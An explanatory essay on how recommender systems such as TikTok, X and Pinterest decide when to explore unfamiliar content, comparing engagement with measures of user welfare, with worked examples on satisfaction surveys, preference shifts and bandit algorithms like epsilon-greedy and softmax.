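# Setting exploration in recommender systems for user welfare as well as engagement

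## What exploration is and why it can help or harm the user

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each person, such as videos on TikTok, posts on X, songs on a streaming service, or products in a shop. The largest systems choose from millions or billions of items, based mostly on what people did with earlier recommendations. Exploration means showing someone an item when the system can't confidently predict how they will respond. Exploitation means showing the items the system predicts will score best. Large recommenders generally mix the two. Exploration can lead people to interests they did not know they had. It can also show them harmful material, and if they watch it, the system may learn to show them more.

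### How a feed comes together

The short-video app TikTok says its recommender system works in steps. The system first retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation. Models then predict how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or skip each one, and the system combines these predictions into a score and ranks the videos by it. If some of the top videos are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound, the system swaps in others. Other rules also apply, such as one that keeps videos by creators under 16 out of the feed.

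More detail is available for X, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline to the components that feed it. Each time a user opens the app, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. A ranking model predicts 15 probabilities for every candidate, one for each kind of engagement (engagement being observed behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time). The base score is a weighted sum:

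score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Filters before and after this step remove old, already seen or unsafe posts, and a last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. According to the description that X (2026) published with a later version of the code, blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that the user would probably block ranks lower.

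People choose those weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. That change would alter the feed even if the model's predictions stayed the same. Engineers use "reward" to mean the number they train a recommender to maximize, such as watch time, a blend of clicks and likes, or a satisfaction survey score.

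Some recommender systems are getting simpler. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that one model at Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. But a single model still learns from user behaviour, which causes the difficulty.

### Why the system learns only about what it shows

The system logs every response and uses the log to train the next version of the model. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) defines the resulting loop as one in which users' choices shape the data and models trained on that data influence users' next choices. An item that nobody sees produces no responses. If a feed never includes astronomy, the log holds no evidence of whether the user would have liked it, and the model's prediction doesn't change.

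In that study's simulation of online shopping, the loop concentrated purchases on a small set of items under most of the recommenders tried. *Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2022), the abstract of a conference talk, describes the same "rich gets richer" pattern for content and adds that the loop also confines people to what they already know. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, only 6.2% of what users saw came from categories they had not recently encountered.

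A model can overrate or underrate what it has little data on. Fan and colleagues compared predicted clicks with actual clicks and found that the Taobao ranker overestimated by about 4% in familiar categories and by about 15% in unfamiliar ones. They explain that when the model has no history linking a user to a category, it falls back on the average response of people who do watch that category, who are keener on it. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has the opposite problem with new uploads. Its ranking model leaned heavily on each item's past engagement, which a new item lacks. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *PinEqualizer* that such a model tends to underpredict for new content and overpredict for old. Because these errors come from different gaps in the data, correcting predictions for topics that are new to one user will not correct them for items that are new to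 everyone, or vice versa.

Some training methods even treat a lack of data about an item as evidence that the user doesn't want it. Generative recommenders produce the code of a user's next item much as a language model produces the next word, and engineers often refine them with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, point out that the log holds only one next item per user, so this training can lower the probability of other plausible items as if they were wrong. On Amazon reviews of office products, the first ten recommendations improved, but the share of users whose real next item appeared anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%.

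### Three purposes, and who pays for each

Exploration breaks the loop by collecting responses that the log would otherwise lack. Platforms explore for three purposes, which are often treated as one even though the benefits and downsides fall on different people.

One purpose of exploration is to reduce the model's uncertainty. Showing a user an item the model is unsure about yields information whether or not the user likes it. That information improves recommendations for everyone the model later serves, but the user who received a bad recommendation bears the harm. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) gives the usual reason platforms see exploration as a risk to satisfaction, which is that the items chosen often don't match the user's interests. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How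 Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, treat this as an externality, a side effect that one party's presence imposes on another, because the current user is made worse off for the benefit of future users. They also prove, for a standard mathematical model of the problem, that the presence of a majority group can lower the rewards a minority receives, and that in a certain sense no algorithm can avoid this.

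Item exploration benefits creators most directly. It aims to learn about new or rarely shown items and give them an audience. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes the "traffic pool" that video platforms use for an unknown creator. The system shows a new video to about a hundred people who may be interested. If the video does better than similar ones, the system shows it to about five hundred, and so on upward. The platform gets fresh material, and later viewers get a video that has already done well with others, but the first hundred viewers test it without having volunteered.

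Pinterest's figures suggest that exploration can benefit users too, at least by the platform's own measures. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that their system contributed to a 350% increase in the number of times users saw fresh content. To test the value of this content, they limited a holdout group to content from before the experiment began and compared it with everyone else, for whom they removed an equal amount of content at random. The long-term gain in retention outweighed the short-term loss in engagement. Retention means that people keep coming back, which is some evidence that they value the service but far from proof that it is good for them.

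User exploration is exploration done to help someone discover interests outside their history. It is the easiest of the three kinds to defend to the user, because the person who sees the less certain recommendations is also the one who benefits. It also has the most direct experimental support. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on a Google platform with billions of users. The modified reward counted a recommendation four times as much when the user responded well to it and it came from a topic they had not touched in the past week. A surprising item that the user ignored earned nothing extra. In a six-week live experiment, the platform's main measure of user enjoyment rose significantly, people came back on more days, and the range of topics they interacted with widened over time relative to the control group.

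A single recommendation can serve all of these purposes at once. TikTok (2023) says its feed deliberately includes some videos that do not appear relevant to a user's expressed interests, both to let users discover new categories and creators and to help the system learn what is popular among wider audiences, so that it can serve other people better. Both reasons are probably sincere. But a platform needs exploration for its creators and its data regardless, so the claim that a given exploratory video is there for the user's benefit needs its own evidence.

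### A varied feed may contain no exploration

Exploration involves uncertainty about what the user likes, but it is easy to confuse with diversity. TikTok's replacement of similar videos is an example of dispersion, a rule that limits how often similar items appear close together. X similarly lowers the scores of posts by an author who already appears in the feed. Neither rule requires uncertainty about the user. Someone who has watched comedy, football and cooking for years can get a feed that alternates among all three, with every item being exploitation. A feed can also be monotonous while the system explores, as when it shows ten comedy clips from ten unknown creators and is unsure about every clip.

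The Google experiments show that a system can become much more varied without helping users find new interests. Besides the reward for new interests, Chen and colleagues tried a method that spreads recommendations more evenly over the whole catalogue. At one setting, the two methods produced nearly the same topic diversity in offline tests (0.861 for the even spread, 0.860 for the reward). But they differed in serendipity, which the researchers define as the share of recommendations that are on a topic new to the user and that the user responds to. The even spread scored 0.033, below the unmodified system's 0.037, while the reward scored 0.044. In live tests, only the reward improved enjoyment, and the even spread at that setting did slightly worse than the unmodified system. Both methods count as exploration, so the comparison is between two kinds of exploration.

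Random novelty did no better at Taobao. Fan and colleagues inserted randomly selected items from unfamiliar categories, which changed the number of categories people discovered by +0.12% and video views by -0.17%, neither statistically significant. They then tried items from unfamiliar categories that the ranker had scored highly in the previous 30 days but that had not made it into the feed. Showing these raised the number of discovered categories by 3.47%. This is a borderline case of exploration because the items are new to the user but, according to the researchers, the ranker's predictions for them are fairly certain. Novelty to the user and uncertainty for the system are separate properties, so a policy that aims at one may deliver little of the other.

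### How exploration can leave a user worse off

Too little exploration leaves people with a narrow feed. Chen and colleagues note that concentrating on known interests also produces satiation, so people enjoy even their favourite subjects less. Unlimited exploration is risky for a different reason, which is that the least is known about the newest items. TikTok uses automated systems and human moderators to screen uploads before they become eligible for recommendation, and Pinterest removes low-quality and rule-breaking content before selecting what to explore. This moderation establishes whether an item breaks a rule, but not how it will affect a particular viewer, let alone how fifty similar items would.

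The most serious trouble comes from what the system learns afterwards. In an invented example, a user has so far watched only comedy, and the platform could also show astronomy or extreme dieting. The watch fraction is the average share of a video that this user watches. Welfare is how well each video serves the user, by their own considered judgement and wellbeing, with zero as neutral.

| Topic | Average watch fraction | Welfare per video | Rank by engagement | Rank by welfare |
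|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar comedy | 0.65 | +0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Astronomy | 0.40 | +0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Extreme dieting | 0.70 | −0.8 | 1 | 3 |

A system that never explores shows the user 100 comedy videos. The user watches the equivalent of 65 complete videos, and total welfare is +20. Suppose the system instead tries one astronomy video and one dieting video, and assume for simplicity that one view reveals each topic's average. If the reward is watch time, the remaining 98 videos are all about dieting. Viewing rises 7% to 69.7 complete videos, so an engineer who looked only at viewing would record the experiment as a success, but welfare falls to −78.6.

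With welfare as the reward, the same two trial videos lead to 98 on astronomy and a total welfare of +58.6. But viewing drops to 40.3, which is 38% below the comedy feed, and few businesses would readily accept that. The arithmetic is crude, because users don't want 98 astronomy videos in a row and no platform observes welfare as directly as watch time, but it does separate two harms. The trial dieting video lowers the user's welfare by 0.8, even under the better reward. Under the worse reward, the 98 dieting videos that follow lower it by another 78.4.

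Real feeds do follow up on what people watch. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Train Your TikTok* advises readers who want more niche subjects to search for them, because once the app registers that a user has watched a niche video it showed them, the topic gradually becomes a regular part of the feed. That is a good result for a favourite obscure musician, but the same mechanism applies to the diet. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found something similar in a field experiment. The mix of content in users' feeds remained altered after a temporary campaign that pushed celebrity content, and the researchers' best explanation is that the campaign had trained the recommender. The effects were modest. The clearest increases in the share of celebrity content were 1.13% and 1.71% in relative terms, among users who had previously seen a moderate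 amount of it.

Engagement can also influence exploration before an item's first view. Pinterest cannot try out every new upload, so it ranks them by predicted engagement and explores the most promising. An item counts as a success and leaves the exploration pool once it has enough positive engagement. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting people's time on dull content, but in the invented example it would also put dieting first.

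## Choosing what to measure as user welfare

The table of comedy, astronomy and dieting videos had a column for welfare. Real platforms have no such column, so they use something they can record instead. Their choice matters a great deal for exploration because the recorded number determines which unfamiliar items the system shows again.

Engagement is the usual measure of user welfare, and there is a reasonable case for it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop with people from seven major platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and came back less often than users with ranked feeds. The ranked feeds used many signals besides engagement, so we can't attribute the whole difference to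 engagement. Still, people tend to click on things they like, though they also click on things they wish they hadn't.

### When impulses and considered preferences conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. When a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, the host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. Their model splits each user into an impulsive side ("system 1") and a considered side ("system 2"), and treats the considered side's preferences as what the user really wants.

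The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered side.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, which the researchers call "moreishness".

If an item hooks the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to leave. At the start of a session the considered side gains v − W per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and each one costs W, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive side. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding up:

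average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered side also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates all of this and stays away if the utility would be negative.

Take W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, and let the platform try out content that is more and more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
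| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, use nearly doubles but the user loses nine-tenths of the benefit. An engineer watching session length would see steady progress until p passed about 0.91, when the user would quit "cold turkey".

Now suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and finds content that holds the considered side's interest for longer, with q at about 0.947. Sessions again average 19 items, but utility is 19 instead of 1. An exploring system that keeps whatever lengthens sessions can't distinguish these two kinds of content from session lengths alone.

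Moreish content isn't always bad in this model. If an item's value also rises with p, from 2 towards 3, utility climbs from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68 before falling. Engagement is a good guide to utility only up to that point. The platform in the model fails even though it wants its users to be happy, because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. A well-meaning browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed using the same data would make the same mistake. The model is theoretical, though, and gives no estimate of p for any real feed.

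### A loss that occurs even when people choose well

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) show in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that engagement can fail badly as a measure of welfare even for users without this inner conflict. In their model, a user sees two items at a time and always picks the best option among the two items and leaving. Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. Niche items have a high base value for a few users and −1 for the rest, with an average of zero. If one user in a hundred loves the niche, a niche item has a base value of 99 for that user. The model adds some random variation to these base values.

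Engagement here means how often the user picks anything. With two popular items on offer, users pick one about 84% of the time. Niche lovers, who make up 1% of users, pick something nearly every time they are offered a niche item, so serving them perfectly raises average engagement by less than 0.2 percentage points. But when a niche item takes one of the two places, everyone else's engagement drops to about 76%. Besbes and colleagues prove that if niche lovers are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement never shows a niche item to anyone.

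They compare the popular-only feed with a policy that starts with a mix of popular and niche items and then adapts to what each user picks. For a platform that puts a lot of weight on the future, the mixed start lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. Neither policy measures utility, so the platform would see only its engagement figures, which put the popular-only feed slightly ahead, and not the loss in utility.

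The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that a few enthusiasts get enormous value from niche content. When the researchers simulated other distributions of taste, engagement and utility conflicted where few users liked niche content. Their model also leaves out inconsistent preferences, so it does not show that exploration alone improves welfare when users choose impulsively. The mixed policy works because users pick what is good for them. If the niche item were a dieting video that users found hard to stop watching, the same policy would learn from their impulsive choices.

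### What Twitter users said about Twitter's choices

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's engagement-based algorithm shows people with what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

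Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones (researchers often call 0.2 a small effect). They rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed far more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the service, so for politics, time spent and stated preference conflicted.

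The researchers also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Using hostility to break ties fixed much of this. Because the re-ranking drew on so few tweets, it can't show what a platform choosing from millions would produce.

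Milli and colleagues published the audit in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. X has changed the algorithm since the audit, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit is strong evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ on a large platform, but weaker evidence of how much they differ today.

### Satisfaction surveys and models that predict the answers

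The obvious remedy is to ask people. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen, with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. The answers arrive quickly, but clicks and watch times are so much more numerous that the answers would have little effect in ordinary training. The company therefore had to give the survey its own small set of model parameters.

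To get a score for every video, platforms train a model to predict what each user would have answered. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. More recent results look better. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's older rules of thumb were right 48.3% of the time when they marked a video as a true interest, while the new model was right 63.2% of the time. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose, by 5.2%.

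Meta's model for predicting survey answers takes the main ranking model's engagement predictions as inputs. Those predictions are least accurate for topics a user has never seen, as the Taobao figures showed, so the predicted survey answers are probably least accurate there too. A platform that wants to know whether its exploratory items satisfy people should survey them about those items far more often than about the rest of the feed.

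When the question appears also matters. Kuaishou asks only after a user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that the user has seen enough to judge. Someone who swipes away an unwelcome exploratory video after two seconds is never asked, so exploration will look more popular than it is. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys at Meta that avoid this by appearing at random, whether the user watched or skipped. The researchers then weight the answers so that respondents resemble users as a whole.

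Better sampling doesn't help if the survey question measures the wrong thing. A person developing an eating disorder may truthfully answer that dieting videos match their interests "a great deal". Interest is part of welfare, and may be most of it for most videos, but the exceptions are the cases that designers of an exploration policy have to worry about.

A recommender can also ask users how much they expect to like an item before showing it. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied members of the film site MovieLens and found that a member's guess about a specific film predicted their later rating better than all the machine signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. Members left most prompts unanswered, and those who felt surest were somewhat too optimistic. Guessing is also too much effort for a six-second video. But for a film, a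 podcast series or a new topic, asking first could spare users from trying something they won't like.

### "Not interested" and report buttons

When a user presses "not interested", the objection is clear and the system can use it at once. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers the most robust evidence of users' long-term interests to be the preferences they express through controls and settings. Where those are missing, its *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests using the accounts people follow, surveys, and predictions based on surveys.

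The problem with explicit feedback is that few people give it. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of users touched any ranking control apart from following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even such rare feedback was useful. When Facebook added a dislike-prediction model to its ranking, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%.

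Most people who dislike a video scroll past without pressing a feedback button, so the absence of a complaint doesn't show that they liked it. People who do use the buttons aren't typical, and some have other motives, such as reporting an opponent's posts to reduce their reach. Platforms respond by capping each user's influence or giving users trust scores. Exploration also makes negative feedback harder to interpret, because someone who rejects their first astronomy video may dislike astronomy, that presenter, or long videos. The section on user control covers whether pressing the button changes the feed.

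### Long-term retention

Retention covers every user, needs no survey, and reflects a more deliberate choice than a click does. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's considered side decides whether to open the app, so a return visit shows that the user expects to gain something, but not how much. The user in the fourth row of the table, who gets a utility of 1, opens the app just as the user with a utility of 10 does, so a platform could cut a user's utility from 10 to 1 without losing a visit.

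Changes in retention also take a long time to appear. Cunningham and colleagues recount that Facebook removed some of the quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower than the holdout group's after three weeks but higher after three months. A company that judges an exploration policy after two weeks may therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

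Bakhshi and colleagues tried to shorten the wait by asking people, right after a video, how likely they were to return for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers predicted whether people came back the next day better than engagement or other survey questions did, and ranking by them improved retention in a 14-day experiment. This is useful if retention is the goal, but people who return tomorrow may not be glad about it next year, and a person with a compulsive habit might truthfully answer "very likely". A platform can also raise retention by sending more notifications, which few users would consider a benefit.

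### Regret and "worth your time" questions

Engagement doesn't capture what users think on reflection, but asking whether something was worth their time can. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content using predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

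Answers to these questions are as sparse as answers to other surveys, and they are sensitive to wording. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get people to answer anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. A company can also experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a decision it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

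Users usually regret an evening or a month of scrolling, so regret comes later than a judgment of one video and can't be traced to a particular recommendation. That makes it nearly useless for training. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes using it instead as an outside check, with researchers surveying users about regret and loss of self-control. A high rate suggests that the platform's own measures aren't working. Because outsiders write the questions, the platform can't choose ones that make it look good.

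### Wellbeing scales

Standard questionnaires on life satisfaction, mood or mental health come closest to what most people mean by welfare. They are also the hardest to change, because a feed is a small part of a person's life. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically shifted such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general wellbeing from a six-month holdout.

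Results like this are weak evidence of safety, because a 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for many people but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. Narrow questions can detect effects that general ones miss. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, although general wellbeing didn't change. For an exploration policy, it would make sense to ask users about the specific harms it might cause, such as unwanted content about dieting or self-harm, and to survey enough vulnerable users to measure the effects on them separately.

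### Matching the measure to the decision

A platform can use different measures for different purposes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the measures in a ranking formula, those used to decide whether to launch a change (usually after one or two weeks), and those tracked against a holdout for six to twelve months. Only predicted survey answers and predicted dislikes are plentiful enough to use alongside engagement in the formula, so they are the realistic candidates for the reward in exploration. Retention and regret belong in the long holdout comparison. Wellbeing scales can at best show that something has gone badly wrong. Keeping at least one measure out of the formula is also wise, because the system will learn to raise any measure it trains on, including in ways that don't help the user.

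Employees' pay and promotion matter too. If a company surveys user welfare carefully but promotes engineers for increasing time spent, they will work toward that instead of welfare. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by researchers and technologists, recommends that platforms publish their ranking weights, the metrics they use for long-term user value and the metrics by which they judge their product teams. It also recommends that platforms without good information about long-term value to minors give minors a non-personalized feed by default, which would rule out personalized exploration for them until the platform had measured that value.

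The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a later commentary, says the use of surveys as ranking signals is "far from pervasive" and reports that most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a quarter. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published work on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people's experience of it, so choosing when to survey them is partly guesswork.

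### A feed can help society and annoy its users

Some proposed measures concern society more than the individual user. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings favoured constructive posts, and one of these also pushed down toxic ones. Others inserted news or posts that challenge political stereotypes. A browser extension altered the feeds of volunteers on desktop computers, and the analysis covered 9,386 people, including a control group.

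On average, the rankings reduced hostility between supporters of opposing parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's existing ranking was not the best available for holding attention. The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and users reported slightly worse experiences of the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

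The conflict is plainer in the individual rankings. Adding news produced one of the two clear reductions in hostility (0.044) but also the largest fall in reported experience (0.068). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that negative news is unpleasant and that the inserted posts, which came from accounts people didn't follow, may have displaced posts they valued. Exploration often makes the same kind of swap, so it could also worsen people's experience. The effects are all small, and people on phones might have reacted differently. Northwestern University (2026) reports a better result for users from a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky, where more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content and people enjoyed the platform about as much as before. Bluesky's users lean left, which may have made the diversity easier to accept.

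### Is choosing a welfare measure paternalistic?

Critics of welfare measures can object that a company should not decide what is good for people. They could say that someone who watches three hours of celebrity gossip may simply like it, and that an engineer who calls this a failure of the viewer's "considered preferences" is imposing their own taste.

The usual reply is that somebody has to choose the reward in any case. Ranking by watch time favors users' impulses, and users never agreed to that either. Surveys, settings and "not interested" buttons at least rely on what users say they want. This is a good answer to the charge that measuring welfare is *more* paternalistic than measuring engagement, but it doesn't settle whether a user's impulsive or considered preferences should count. Kleinberg and colleagues start from the considered preferences without arguing for that choice at length,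 and people sometimes give surveys the answers they think they ought to give. A user who claims to want documentaries and then enjoys a silly video has not necessarily made a mistake.

The objection is stronger when the measure comes from outside the user. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had not asked for a feed that would make them less partisan, and on average they liked the result slightly less. There may still be good reasons to make such a change, as there are for limiting noise or pollution, but those reasons concern its effects on other people. A platform that calls the change an improvement in user welfare is misdescribing it. A platform also misdescribes user welfare when it measures it with a survey question chosen because it gave the answers the company wanted. An honest platform would report effects on users and effects on society separately, and let users see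 which of them the feed is designed to raise.

### When exploration changes the preferences that judge it

All of these measures assume that the user's preferences stay fixed during measurement, but exploration is partly an attempt to change them. Suppose a user rates comedy 7 out of 10 and astronomy 4. After the feed keeps offering astronomy for three months, the same user rates astronomy 8 and comedy 5. A feed full of astronomy scores 4 by the old preferences and 8 by the new ones, so it looks like a mistake or a success depending on which the platform uses. The numbers could have been the same if the topic had been extreme dieting, so the user's later approval isn't enough to show that exploration did them good.

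*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) offers a partial answer. Its method estimates how a recommender would shift users' preferences before a company deploys it. The method then compares the resulting preferences with ones the recommender did not shape, such as the user's initial preferences and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. The researchers call shifts that pass such tests "safe shifts". In their simulations, recommenders penalized for unwanted shifts stayed significantly closer to the safe ones.

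It is hard to choose a benchmark for exploration. Using people's starting preferences would penalize every new interest, including the ones they are grateful for. Random recommendations are a fairer benchmark, because a person who would have come to love astronomy from an even sample of topics has hardly been manipulated. But a random feed isn't neutral, because it depends on what people happen to upload. A platform can supplement these benchmarks by asking users in advance which subjects they would be glad to get absorbed in and which they would be sorry about. It can also compare users' later preferences with those of similar users who got no exploration.

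None of this supplies a ground truth for human preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that none exists. They suggest checking instead whether the model correctly predicts behaviour. But the method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. If that assumption ignores impulses, the model could predict every click and still be wrong about what the user wanted, both before and after the shift.

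## Choosing an exploration algorithm

Once a platform has chosen a reward, it needs a rule for deciding which uncertain items to show. Most of these rules come from research on multi-armed bandits, a problem named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but never learns what reward the other arms would have given. In a recommender, an arm can be a video, a creator or a whole topic.

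For the invented user from earlier, the recommender has three arms: comedy, extreme dieting and astronomy. Suppose this user has now seen 100 videos, of which 87 were comedy, 9 dieting and 4 astronomy, and that the observed averages match the true ones. The average watch fractions are then 0.65 for comedy, 0.70 for dieting and 0.40 for astronomy, and the average welfare values are +0.2, −0.8 and +0.6, in the same order.

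### What a low-regret guarantee covers

Researchers usually judge bandit algorithms by their regret. The word has a technical meaning here that has nothing to do with whether users regret their evening. It is the gap between the reward from always choosing the best arm and the reward from the arms the algorithm chose:

R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

μ* is the average reward of the best arm, and μ(a₁) is the average reward of the arm chosen in round 1, and so on.

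If the reward is watch fraction, dieting is the best arm. Each comedy video adds 0.05 to the regret and each astronomy video adds 0.30, so the 100 videos have a total regret of 5.55. If the reward is welfare, astronomy is the best arm and the same 100 videos have a regret of 47.4. A feed of 100 dieting videos would have zero regret by watch fraction but a regret of 140 by welfare, the highest possible.

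*Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) restates a classical result by Lai and Robbins that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Theorists say that an algorithm "solves" the bandit problem if its regret grows no faster than that. Logarithms grow slowly, so such an algorithm makes mistakes less and less often. But when the reward is watch fraction, every video that isn't about dieting counts as a mistake, so the guarantee implies that the feed will end up almost entirely about dieting.

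The same algorithms can serve people well if the reward is well chosen. In Slivkins's list of applications, the reward in a medical trial is the patient's health outcome, while the reward in a recommender is 1 if the user follows the recommendation. Kuleshov and Precup used data from a real trial of opioid addiction treatments to simulate assigning the treatments with bandit algorithms. In the simulation, at least 50% more patients were treated successfully, with fewer adverse effects.

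The basic theory also assumes that each arm's average reward stays fixed, although people tire of topics, and that the system can learn only from the immediate response to each recommendation. Zhu and Van Roy's *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2023) drops the second assumption. Its method probes for delayed feedback in the user's later behaviour, and it did much better than existing algorithms in simulators. This could help the system recommend an astronomy series that takes three episodes to grow on someone. If the delayed feedback is viewing time, it could also lead the system to promote a dieting video that sets off a long viewing binge.

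### Exploring at random

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε, the system shows the item with the highest average reward so far. With probability ε, it picks at random from all K items, including the current favourite. This gives:

- probability of the current favourite = 1 − ε + ε/K
- probability of each other item = ε/K

With ε = 0.1 and three topics, the favourite appears 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time. If ε is constant, these rates stay the same even after thousands of views have shown which topic is best. If welfare is the reward, astronomy becomes the favourite, but one recommendation in 30 is still about dieting, however badly dieting has scored.

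One remedy is to lower ε over time. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a schedule, ε = K/(d²t), under which regret grows only logarithmically. But d must be smaller than the gap between the best arm and the next best, which nobody knows in advance. In the running example the gap in watch fraction is 0.05, so ε would stay at 1, and the entire feed would be random, for the first 1,200 videos.

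Boltzmann sampling, also called softmax, chooses better-scoring items more often instead of treating all the non-favourites alike:

probability of item i = exp(mean of i / τ) / sum of exp(mean of j / τ) over all items j

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Near zero, the system nearly always picks the option with the highest estimated reward, and at very high temperatures it picks all options about equally often. With watch fraction as the reward and τ = 0.1, the user would get dieting content 60% of the time, comedy 37% and astronomy 3%. With welfare as the reward and the same temperature, the probability of dieting content falls below one in a million. Raising τ to 1 increases it to 13%, so a carelessly set temperature can undo the benefit of a good reward.

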